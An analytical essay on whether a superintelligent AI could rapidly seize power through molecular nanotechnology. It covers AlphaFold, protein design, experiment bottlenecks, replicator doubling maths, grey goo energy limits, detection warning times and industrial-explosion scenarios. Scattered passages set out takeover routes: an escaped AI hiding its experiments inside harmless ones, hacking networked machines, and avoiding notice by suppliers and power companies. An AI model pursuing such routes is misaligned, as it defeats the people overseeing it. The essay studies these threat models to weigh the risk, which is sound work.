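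DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided both problems because it doesn't simulate folding. It starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and looks up related sequences from other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses many such clues to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold 2 was often about as accurate as experiments.

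This counts in Yudkowsky's favour. The critics had assumed that a problem can't be easier than known methods make it. Treating seventh-power scaling as a law of nature is the same mistake.

But AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. In the formula *T* = *C*/*s* + *A*, most of the acting time *A* had already passed when DeepMind started. No similar archive exists for placing carbon atoms on diamond, since nobody seems to have done it. An AI could calculate its own examples, but a network trained on them would learn any errors in the calculations. AlphaFold 2's success is therefore good evidence that an AI could find patterns that people had missed in a large body of measurements, but much weaker evidence that it could manage without the measurements.

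Others doubted that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem completely. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that its predictions had low confidence in some regions and were less accurate for long loops, and that it couldn't predict how proteins fold when they interact. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, reduced this last problem by predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules. But it predicts a structure, and designing a machine also requires knowing how that structure moves.

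### From predicting shapes to designing proteins

An engineer starts with a job to do and has to find a protein that does it. In *For FAI*, the 2013 forum discussion of nanotechnology as an example, one participant argued that this is much harder than predicting how a given protein folds. Another replied that the AI could search only among proteins it knew how to evaluate. Programmers do something similar. They write working programs even though no method can predict what every possible program will do.

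Protein designers have since shown that the reply was basically right. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature. In 2023 the group introduced RFdiffusion, a program that starts with a random cloud of points and gradually turns it into a plausible protein. About 19 percent of the proteins it designed to bind to chosen targets worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the success rate of the group's earlier method. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested at most 20 designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one antibody worked. By 2026 several companies were using tools like these to design drugs.

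Gripping a target is a much simpler job than picking up a molecule, moving it, releasing it and doing the same again a million times. And 19 percent, though remarkable, means that four designs in five still failed. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins and each design has a 19 percent chance of working, independently of the others. An AI that made one design for each part would get all ten right with probability

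$$0.19^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about once in 16 million attempts. But if it ordered 25 designs for each part and tested all 250 separately, the chance of finding at least one of every part would be

$$\left(1 - 0.81^{25}\right)^{10} \approx 95\%$$

An AI could test a few hundred molecules at the same time, in one round of experiments. A second round would show whether the parts work together. An AI that could run both rounds would be in a much better position than one that couldn't test anything, so it matters a lot whether people mean "few experiments" or "none".

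### Whether nanotechnology was a good example

Forum users had been arguing about this for years. The materials scientist who started the discussion *For FAI* compared making assemblers to shaking a bin of Lego while blindfolded, but was less interested in proving nanotechnology impossible than in why people worried about AI kept mentioning it. Phrases like "cracks protein folding" seemed to ignore all the physics. The scientist argued that an AI slightly better than people at planning and manipulation could rig elections and win allies without nanotechnology, so including it made the story less probable and was likely to put off the scientists whom AI safety researchers wanted to attract.

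Yudkowsky replied that *Nanosystems* had already covered the physics "in quite amazing detail". The materials scientist answered that this might be settled for Yudkowsky but not for the audience, and admitted to not having finished the book in three days. Some participants thought this dodged the issue, since the complaint had shifted from missing physics to publicity.

Others defended the example because it gives one definite way a computer could act without human hands, which helps people who think that's impossible. A critic answered that the same reasoning would justify using the devil as an example. That is a little unfair, since nanotechnology, unlike the devil, has technical work behind it. But a vivid example needs to be roughly right if it is meant to change what people expect.

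One participant, who had tried to make a career of molecular nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003, thought that Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines went well beyond anything Drexler had said. The participant thought the AI would take longer than Yudkowsky expected unless it had very powerful quantum computers, which might make the Schrödinger equation manageable. When someone asked how natural selection had managed without quantum computers, the reply was that it had used trial and error, and that an AI would do this faster and with fewer errors.

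The same participant asked whether Drexler had ever suggested that mail-order proteins could lead to better machines "without lots of trial and error". Drexler warned in 1992 about the number of steps involved, which suggests that a lot of trial and error would be needed. An AI that thinks faster wouldn't necessarily need fewer steps.

### The one-shot dispute

Ten years later, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* set out the case for experiments in more detail. It didn't dispute that self-copying machines might be possible. It argued that an AI can learn from much less data than people can but still needs some, and that some of the missing data is about how these particular molecules behave. To get it, somebody has to make the molecules, build prototypes and report in detail how they fail.

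The author considered several ways around this and saw a problem with each. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every component, and there are no tested components for molecular machinery. Simulation takes too much computation, and physicists who say they have derived something from basic laws have often ignored details, which was justified only by a later experiment. An AI could use living cells, which already copy themselves, but it would have to make them communicate with each other and with the AI before they were much use to it. It might also hide its experiments inside harmless ones, but harmless experiments on something else wouldn't produce the right data.

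If this is correct, people could delay the machines for years by not cooperating, and meanwhile study AIs much more capable than themselves. The author expected the argument to hold for several more years but not forever. More automated factories, better robots, further research on molecular machines and perhaps quantum computers could weaken it.

Yudkowsky replied with the argument about protein folding. The author answered that proteins are an easier case because they are all made of the same few well-understood building blocks, and that knowing a protein's shape still doesn't explain everything it does.

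Several replies defended simulation. One pointed out that people can check a method that needs little computing power against one that needs much more, or against the huge amount of experimental data already on the Internet. The way water heats up, for example, depends on the detailed interactions of a very large number of molecules. Only the basic components need simulations that use a lot of computing power. Engineers study the flow of charge in a transistor closely, but once they understand the transistor, they can design a circuit without repeating that work.

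An AI would need accurate simulations of only a small part of an assembler. Drexler's 1992 arm has about 4 million atoms, but nearly all of them only have to stay in place and bear a load, and methods that need little computation can model that well. The difficult chemistry involves perhaps a few hundred atoms at the tip, though the AI would have to get the tip right for every tool.

When someone asked whether the AI would run simulations or simply think, another participant said that a superintelligence wouldn't distinguish sharply between the two: "You just compute each thing you need to know efficiently." But some problems have no known shortcut. One reply gave the example of Bitcoin mining, in which computers have to guess numbers until one works. Someone else said that an AI that had just escaped onto the Internet would have little computing power, so it would need nanotechnology to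 build more computers and more computers to design the nanotechnology.

The person who wrote the longest reply quoted Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance* on how engineers cope with ignorance. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses. Even now, they find the strength of a grade of steel by pulling a sample until it breaks, because that is easier than calculating it from physical laws. Water flows chaotically in a pipe, but the tap still works because its design doesn't depend on the details of the flow. The person who quoted the book thought an AI could allow for its ignorance in the same way, and could also build machines that run some of their own experiments.

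Drexler's examples are good, but they support the case for needing experiments at least as well. Somebody had to test the steel by pulling it until it broke, and bridge builders learned from bridges that fell down. The post agrees that engineers find ways to make unpredictable things reliable, but adds that this usually takes many experiments, as it did with the transistor. A self-correcting design is a better idea because the machine would run the tests itself. However, this makes the first machine more complicated, since it has to work well enough to test anything.

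The two sides were closer than they sounded. The person who quoted Drexler wouldn't have bet either way at even odds on whether a superintelligence could design such machines without any earlier experiments, but would have said yes if forced to choose. The post argued that even 10,000 parallel attempts wouldn't be enough, because the AI would still need to learn from the results and try again.

The disagreement was mainly about whether the AI would lack computing power or information. In a separate argument, one person guessed that 10,000 of the smartest engineers, given a billion years to think but almost no experiments and limited computing, would have a 40 percent chance of working out nanotechnology. A nanotechnology entrepreneur replied by asking how many fingers they were holding behind their back, a question that a billion years of thought wouldn't answer.

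The laws behind most of chemistry are known and the answers follow from them, so a good enough thinker might work them out, as with a very hard chess problem. But an AI can't deduce some facts about a real laboratory, such as how clean a particular surface is or which impurities a supplier left in the bottle. A robust design can tolerate some variation in these conditions, but only a test will show whether it tolerates enough.

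### What AI can calculate now

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI could do the calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a computer and web access, solved 49 at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without the web it still solved 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. The researchers had at first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

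Astra solved all four of the problems about electronic structure, the branch of physics that a designer of tool tips would need most. So an AI can already do much of the expert calculation in premise 2 quickly and at almost no cost, which means *C* in the formula is shrinking fast.

Models score lower on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which also consists of research-level physics. The best score is 35.7 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems were, if anything, more advanced, and noted that some physics benchmarks may contain marking errors.

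In the one problem that no AI solved, the AI was given a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it. This meant working backwards from a result to its cause, as a designer does. It is very weak evidence, though, because it is only one problem and it also involved some wordplay.

All 50 problems were well defined and solvable with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues stress that researchers reach such calculations only late in the process, after choosing a good question and making it calculable. In their experience, AI agents were still poor at changing direction when a problem turned out to be too hard, which somebody designing an assembler would have to do constantly. These weaknesses may not last, since AI has already solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But the problems in *TheoPhysEval* required no laboratory work, so the results provide little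 evidence about *A*. A designer could calculate perfectly how carbon behaves on an ideal diamond surface and still not know what the surface in the laboratory is like.

### Laboratories run by AI

If experiments are unavoidable, an AI could at least run them faster. In a 2018 talk quoted in the long reply to the nanobots post, the biologist Dan Gibson described a machine that receives a genetic sequence by email and turns it into DNA, proteins or viruses without human intervention. The machine did in one to two days work that had taken weeks or months.

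Other machines also choose the experiments. In 2020 a robot at the University of Liverpool moved around an ordinary laboratory and ran 688 experiments in eight days, looking for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. It found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started with. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who examined the data argued that the system had misread its measurements and had made nothing new. The robots carried out the syntheses, but the software was not good enough at identifying the products. A more capable AI would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

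In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to make proteins more cheaply outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, and the cost fell by 40 percent. That is far more experiments than a person could plan by hand, but GPT-5 still had to wait for each round's results before planning the next.

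Automation therefore helps more with running many experiments than with running many rounds. If Gibson's one to two days applied to every round, ten rounds of protein design would take 10 to 20 days, compared with 40 days by mail order. A hundred rounds would still take at least three months. Better simulation could probably help an AI most by reducing the number of rounds it needed, perhaps to ten where people would need a hundred.

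These figures apply to proteins and to materials that laboratories already know how to handle. Mechanosynthesis on diamond needs equipment that hardly anyone has. The nanotechnology entrepreneur thought that even a laboratory willing to help would first need years to make the special molecules for the tools and find out what its surfaces really look like.

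## From a first device to machines on a large scale

An AI with a perfect design would have only a file on a computer. It would still have to get a first device made with existing equipment (premise 3), multiply that device until it had tonnes of machinery (premise 4), and finish before anyone could respond (premise 5).

### What comes in the post

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that going from a first device to machines on a large scale would take many years, perhaps decades. An AI that wanted to overpower governments would need computers, power supplies, raw materials and large factories. It would probably also need employees, and lawyers to obtain permits and write contracts. Better technology could speed up construction, but somebody would first have to build it using existing methods.

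In the comments, a reader called Denkenberger brought up Yudkowsky's mail-order proteins. The post's author replied that the amount of protein anyone can get by mail in a few days is far too small to make weapons that could threaten an army. To make its own protein, an AI would need large laboratories, which take time to build and equip. The author thought an AI could overcome these obstacles, but not within days.

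Denkenberger answered that the first delivery can be tiny if it leads to something that copies itself. An estimate by Freitas (2000) supports this. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* put the minimum size of a basic free-living replicator at 70 million atoms, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. A milligram of protein weighs as much as about 600 billion of these replicators.

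The answer works only if the machines can make all of their own parts. In Yudkowsky's pathway, several generations of better tools have to come before any machine can copy itself. Suppose a later generation can make 99 percent of its own mass, but the other 1 percent consists of special molecules that only a commercial laboratory can supply. A tonne of these machines would contain 10 kilograms of those molecules, or ten million deliveries of a milligram each. The objection about mail-order quantities would then apply in full, much as Hanson's objection applies to a project that gets most of its improvements from outside.

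The copies also have to work. Let *s* be the share of machines that survive one copying cycle, and *c* the average number of working copies that each machine finishes in that time. The number of machines then changes in each cycle by a factor of

$$g = s + c$$

A perfect replicator has *g* = 2. If 90 percent of the machines survive and each finishes 0.9 working copies on average, *g* is 1.8, and growth is only slightly slower. But if half survive and each finishes 0.4 copies, *g* is 0.9, and the machines die out. An early device that breaks down often, or needs purer ingredients than it gets, could easily fall below 1. Its designer would have to find out why and try again, so the slow rounds of experiments would continue, and the small size of the first delivery would still matter, until *g* rose above 1.

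### Nineteen hours or nearly six years

Once the machines can multiply, the time they need depends mainly on how long each copy takes. Going from one of Freitas's replicators to a tonne takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1{,}000\ \text{kg}}{1.7 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{kg}}\right) \approx 69\ \text{doublings}$$

The table also shows the time from a milligram of working replicators and the power the machines would use to turn one tonne into two. The power calculation assumes 100 megajoules per kilogram, which Freitas took from *Nanosystems*. Phoenix's more cautious estimate is about five times as high.

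| Time per copy | One replicator to a tonne | One milligram to a tonne | Power needed to make a second tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler's 1986 figure) | 19 hours | 8 hours | 100 megawatts |
| One day | 10 weeks | 30 days | 1.2 megawatts |
| One month | 5¾ years | 2½ years | 39 kilowatts |

Only the first row clearly meets premise 4's standard of hours or days, and at that speed limits on fuel and cooling would probably slow the machines before their total mass reached a tonne. A copying time of one day would miss the standard by weeks, even though it would be extremely fast for any existing factory.

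### Freitas's estimate of the fastest possible disaster

People worried about machines that copy themselves quickly long before they connected the danger with AI. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this danger "grey goo". The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but he used the name to make the point that machines could wipe out life by copying themselves without being impressive in any other way.

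Freitas made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast this could happen, and called the process "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. He put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Roughly 23 percent of that is carbon, so it could supply at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon-based machines. He thought the simplest replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds. If every new part started work the moment it was finished, converting the biosphere would take

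$$100\ \text{s} \times \ln\left(\frac{1.2 \times 10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{-18}}\right) \approx 7{,}600\ \text{s}$$

or just over two hours. If each machine had to be complete before it could start copying, the same growth would take 109 doublings, or about three hours.

Freitas did not think this could happen. Machines that started in one place and drifted on the wind would need about a month to reach the whole planet, however quickly they multiplied. Energy was a bigger problem. Wood contains about 19 megajoules of chemical energy per kilogram, so a replicator that used 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of machinery would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood.

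Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat. Freitas calculated that if the machines released all the energy in the biosphere quickly, it would heat them and the material around them by about 5,000 degrees, so their food would burn long before they could use it. To avoid this, they would have to work slowly enough for the Earth to radiate the heat into space. An Earth four degrees warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it does now, roughly a thousand times the power that people generated in 2000. Freitas's estimate for the whole conversion at that temperature is therefore

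$$\frac{10^8\ \text{J/kg} \times 5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{kg}}{10^{16}\ \text{W}} = 5 \times 10^7\ \text{s}$$

or about 20 months. Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they warmed it by about 19 degrees, the last 17 doublings would take seven months. Even at the boiling point of water, the final doubling alone would take more than a week.

Replicators consuming the world's living matter would also have to work above a minimum speed, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that they would need to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of it each year to outpace regrowth.

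By Freitas's own figures, the 20-month estimate looks too long. The figure of 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished machinery, but the calculation multiplies it by the mass of all living things, less than a quarter of which could become machines. The resulting total is five times the energy that burning the entire biosphere would release. Counting only the finished machines shortens the estimate to between four and five months.

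Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' email list, criticised the estimate within days of reading it. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that the 20-month estimate assumes the replicators stay slow to avoid attention. He found this absurd, because people would notice the loss of New York without measuring the global temperature. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high. Plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take in, and Drexler believed that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. If the replicators needed 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month scenario would take about three weeks.

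Finney was right that the result depends heavily on efficiency, though nobody has a design that comes near Drexler's theoretical minimum. But an AI would not have to convert the biosphere to defeat its opponents, so the calculation uses the wrong target for an AI takeover. In Freitas's seven-month scenario, heat starts to slow the replicators only when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, as much as 500 large aircraft carriers. The Earth's limited ability to shed heat therefore makes it very unlikely that replicators could consume all life in a few hours, but it does little to stop an AI from building a dangerous quantity of machinery. Heat would limit production in any one place much sooner.

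### Scarce elements and living competitors

Replicators can also run short of ingredients. Freitas compared three published designs for molecular machine parts with the composition of the human body and the Earth's crust. The designs used eight elements, and sulfur was the scarcest relative to the amount needed. It made up between 3.7 and 8 percent of the parts by weight, but only 0.2 percent of the body and even less of the crust. A replicator with that composition could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, because it would spend most of its time waiting for sulfur. At that rate, Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds would become more than 11 hours, and growing from one replicator to a tonne of them would take about a month instead of 19 hours.

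Engineers might find a design that needs less sulfur, just as Freitas expected them to reduce the need for phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. But even plankton, which need very little iron, grow slowly in parts of the open ocean because they lack it. A replicator made mostly of metal would face a much greater shortage outside a factory with a regular supply.

An extreme example comes from the discussion under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, where Denkenberger suggested that replicators could collect uranium from the sea and produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another reader calculated that this would take more seawater than the Mediterranean contains. The calculation is off by a factor of ten, and the right answer is closer to half the Mediterranean, but that hardly makes two hours plausible. Replication adds more machines to collect the uranium, but uranium is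 still rare in seawater, and the water still has to move past the machines. Denkenberger accepted the point about uranium but thought an AI would find some other weapon.

Living cells are a further obstacle, because bacteria and fungi already compete effectively for nearly every source of carbon and energy on the Earth's surface. The same reader thought it would be impressive to build any biological nanotechnology that other organisms didn't immediately eat or sabotage. Denkenberger replied, much as Drexler had, that engineers have better materials and more freedom than evolution, and added that engineers, unlike evolution, don't need a machine to keep working while they build it.

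Engineers have these advantages, but a replicator that lives in the open would lose some of them. It has to keep working while it takes in food, and build its copies without a workshop. If its machinery needs a vacuum, it will need filters as good as a nanofactory's and pumps that use energy a bacterium doesn't need. If it has a diamond shell, it needs a way to open the shell or build a new one around its copy, and nobody knows how to take diamond apart atom by atom at ordinary temperatures. Drexler's example in 1986 was artificial plants that could crowd out real ones because their leaves were as efficient as solar cells. Solar cells do convert more sunlight than leaves, but they have to be made in a factory from very pure silicon, while a leaf grows itself from air, water and soil.

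The case against grey goo is strong for machines that must run on whatever they find, but much weaker for a nanofactory, where pumps and filters can supply pure ingredients, cooling water removes the heat, and no bacteria compete for the feedstock.

### Accidents and deliberate use

*You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" because nanofactories would leave nobody with a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler didn't claim that such a machine was physically impossible. He wished he had chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and had started earlier to describe a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet. *No gooey nonsense* (Drexler, 2008) went further and dismissed the popular scenarios as fantasies that grew from a few statements in his first book.

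Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quoted a more detailed argument from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the group Phoenix worked for. To be grey goo, a single tiny machine would have to do five things: move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into usable ingredients, and build new machines from those ingredients. The small fabricators in a nanofactory can do only the last of these, and they stop working once removed from the factory. The group concluded that molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident.

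That is too confident a claim about a technology nobody has built. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* more carefully describes grey goo as unlikely but possible. But the basic reasoning is sound. A faulty printer prints badly or stops, and no ordinary fault would enable it to find its own paper and ink in a forest. In his earlier paper, Freitas also thought a purely accidental outbreak highly unlikely. He worried more about researchers who might deliberately try to create artificial life, perhaps with programs that imitate evolution.

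This has little bearing on an AI that wants such machines. People may have no incentive to build them, but an AI that planned to do without human power stations might. Drexler thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies, especially when companies and states compete. The same concern applies to an AI's choices.

The engineering part of the argument still applies, whatever the builder's motives. All five abilities have to work together, and an AI would have to develop four of them on top of what a nanofactory needs. Factories would therefore probably be easier to build first, and they might be enough. Open Philanthropy lists the danger of weapons separately from grey goo, because molecular manufacturing could let a very small industrial base produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. In that case the machines would remain under control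 and do what their owner intended.

### How much warning people would get

Each slow step on the critique's list would involve people who might notice something. Suppliers see orders, officials see permit applications, and power companies see how much electricity a site uses. One reader suggested that 20,000 different protein orders in a day might be quite noticeable and might keep the protein-making machines busy. An AI that needed fewer outside parts would leave fewer signs, but a working factory would still need materials and energy and would give off heat.

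The time between noticing the machines and facing a dangerous number of them depends on how quickly they double. If people notice when the machines have a total mass *m*, and the danger becomes overwhelming at a mass *M*, the warning time is

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{M}{m}\right)$$

where *T* is the time per copy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people notice at one kilogram and that a thousand tonnes would be too much to stop. That is 20 doublings. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds, the warning lasts five and a half hours, which is hardly enough to confirm the report and call a meeting. It lasts 20 days if each copy takes a day, and 20 months if each copy takes a month.

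More sensitive instruments would add little warning if the machines copy themselves quickly. Detecting them at one gram instead of one kilogram, a thousandfold improvement, would give people ten more doublings of warning. That is less than three hours at 1,000 seconds per copy, or ten months at a month per copy. However, slower copying also makes the machines give off less heat at any one time, so the extra months would be useful only if people were looking for other signs as well.

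Freitas thought that in every scenario he examined, people could detect the replicators early enough to respond. He recommended that satellites continuously watch the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life that could forage for itself outside a computer simulation, and a long research programme on defences.

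Finney objected that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as nearly automatic. One defence Freitas described was a permanent force of about 10²¹ microscopic robots, using some 10 gigawatts, that would inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone had built it. He also found it odd that the defenders' machines could do all this while the attackers' machines were less efficient than grass. According to Freitas, Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose warnings had helped prompt Freitas's paper, considered such a shield so "outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

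Freitas replied in 2006 that banning the research would leave people with no defence, because the ban would stop only responsible groups. He preferred to outlaw only the most dangerous kinds of machine and to prepare defences in advance.

His case for defence assumes that the defenders' molecular technology is about as good as the attacker's. That might be true if people developed nanofactories before a hostile AI appeared. If the AI came first, people would have to rely on ordinary means, such as cutting off electricity, seizing equipment or bombing a building. These could work well against a factory that needs a power line and a steady supply of coolant, if people found it within the warning time. They would be nearly useless against free-moving replicators that had already spread, although such replicators also face the worst problems with scarce elements, energy and living competitors.

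## Whether a fast takeoff needs nanotechnology

If replicators can't thrive in the wild and a nanofactory takes years to develop, an AI can't use molecular manufacturing to overpower governments within days. It could still become far more intelligent than people in that time, because it can rewrite its software and run more copies of itself without new machinery. It would then have to act through existing means, such as workers, factories, robots, living cells and computer networks. How quickly it could gain power that way doesn't depend on whether Drexler was right about molecular manufacturing.

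### The reply that nanotechnology was only an example

People who expect an AI takeover often answer objections to nanotechnology by saying that it was only ever an example. Yudkowsky's "lower bound" is the best-known version of this reply. By similar reasoning, someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost sure of losing without knowing any of the grandmaster's moves in advance, and finding a flaw in one line of attack hardly improves their chances.

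The chess analogy is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that people are safe because assemblers are impossible, but it gives no reason to expect a quick win. Even the best chess player can't win in one move, because the players take turns. Similarly, an AI that has to wait for deliveries, construction or human decisions can't win as fast as it can think. The chess prediction also rests on a record of many thousands of games, and there is no such record of superintelligences competing with governments.

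The choice of example also made the argument easier to dismiss. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal's 2023 post, notes that Émile Torres, a critic of the effective altruism movement, called the idea of diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. That doesn't follow, for the reason given in the chess comparison, but people who had heard the argument only with this example could easily make the same mistake.

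Critics can accept that nanotechnology was an example and still object that the other routes are slower, which would give people more warning and weaken any first-mover effect. People may also be able to shut down a hostile early AI and try again if it can't yet replace human industry, whereas Yudkowsky usually assumes that they get only one attempt.

More time helps only if people recognise what is happening. An AI that gains influence by being useful might expand for years in full view with its owners' enthusiastic support, and few people would regard the new factories as a warning.

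Without nanotechnology, the quickest way for an AI to act on the physical world is probably to take control of existing machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that AI models had become so good at hacking that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. An AI that broke into a network could immediately use the machines connected to it, but only those machines, and people could disconnect, repair or destroy them. Hacking could therefore produce a crisis within days, but an AI would still need a way to build its own industry before it could do without people.

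### An industrial explosion in three stages

*The industrial explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. It describes three stages, and only the last involves nanotechnology.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. An AI could, for example, talk an untrained worker through repairing an unfamiliar machine. Forethought's researchers think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. If the increase took three years, output would double about every eleven months. People would still do the manual work, so the gains would have to come from better designs, fewer mistakes and less waiting, and eventually there would be little left to improve.

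In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The researchers estimate that, with current physical technology, a fully automated system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in August 2026 from standard data on American industry.

A rough calculation shows what such an estimate requires. Let *a* be the value of new machinery that a dollar's worth of existing machinery can make in a year, and *b* the share of output that goes back into making more machinery. If nothing wears out, the doubling time in years is

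$$\frac{\ln 2}{a\,b}$$

With *a* at 0.7 and everything reinvested, the economy doubles in a year. If four fifths of the output goes to people as food, houses and other goods, doubling takes five years. Doubling every year therefore requires very productive machines and owners willing to spend nearly everything on more of them. An AI that cared only about growth might reinvest that much, but an elected government probably wouldn't.

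In the third stage, very small machines build any structure that physical law allows. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, covers the same stages and includes a case for an economy that doubles every week. Growth that fast presumably belongs to the third stage, since the robots of the second stage need about a year per doubling.

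Even molecular machines that doubled in number every week would be too slow for a takeover within days if the AI had to start with only one. Going from one of Freitas's smallest replicators to a tonne of them takes 69 doublings, or about 16 months at one per week. Robots copy themselves far more slowly but start from a much larger base. An automated industry that began with a thousandth of the world's present output would match all of it after ten doublings, or ten years at one per year.

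Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a factory can build a second factory without any new ideas, while better software always needs some discovery. But industry needs raw materials that software does not. Each doubling of industry takes roughly twice as much metal, energy and land as the one before, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resources as a limit on how long the doubling could continue.

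If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in about 20 months. This would be a slow version of Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, and it would not happen if the others copied the technology, as Hanson expected.

Davidson and MacAskill think authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, so a country could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. In Yudkowsky's scenario this can't happen, because the first AI to get nanotechnology also gets the physical power that comes with it.

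### Growing machines from living things

A commenter on *The industrial explosion* suggested biotechnology as a faster route than robots and an easier one than nanotechnology. Fruit fly populations can double their total mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and metamorphosis shows that a body can take itself apart and rebuild in a different form. The commenter imagined producing huge numbers of small fly-like animals and merging them into large biological robots, which would build factories.

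At that rate, a gram of flies would become a tonne in 20 to 60 days. Real flies achieve this speed, but only while they have enough food, which people currently grow. Nobody has made animals that merge into a working robot, and an AI would have to learn how by breeding them and watching what goes wrong. Each trial would take at least as long as the animals need to develop. As with mail-order proteins, the copying is fast, but the AI first needs a working design to copy.

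Biotechnology could be dangerous much sooner as a weapon, since a disease can spread without industrial support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought publication, lists biological weapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that AI might help to create, along with others that nobody has anticipated. However, an AI that released a disease while it still needed people to run power stations would destroy the industry it relied on.

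### A century of technology in ten years

Nanotechnology is only one item on that list, and the paper's main argument would hold without it. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By the paper's estimate, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if trends at the time continued. Some of that growth would come from AI companies adding chips, but most would come from more efficient software. Once AI effort matched human effort, total research effort would start growing at nearly the AI rate. The paper concludes that a hundred years of technological progress would probably take less than ten.

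The paper predicts that research would speed up most in mathematics, computer science and other subjects that need mostly reasoning or simulation, and much less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

The paper gives a good reason to doubt that ten years would be enough time to respond. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Faster technological progress doesn't by itself make people think faster. So premise 5, that nobody could respond in time, could be partly true even in a takeoff that lasts years, because governments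 might notice every step and still handle most of them badly.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate how much AI would speed up progress. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment over the Internet. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

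Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because it would have to build hardware and run experiments. He finds it just as implausible that extra intelligence would add very little. Drawing on economics, he argues that an air force with pilots but no planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, and that a laboratory may likewise reach a point where another genius makes no difference.

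He lists five things that could become scarce in this way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many useful changes.
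- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

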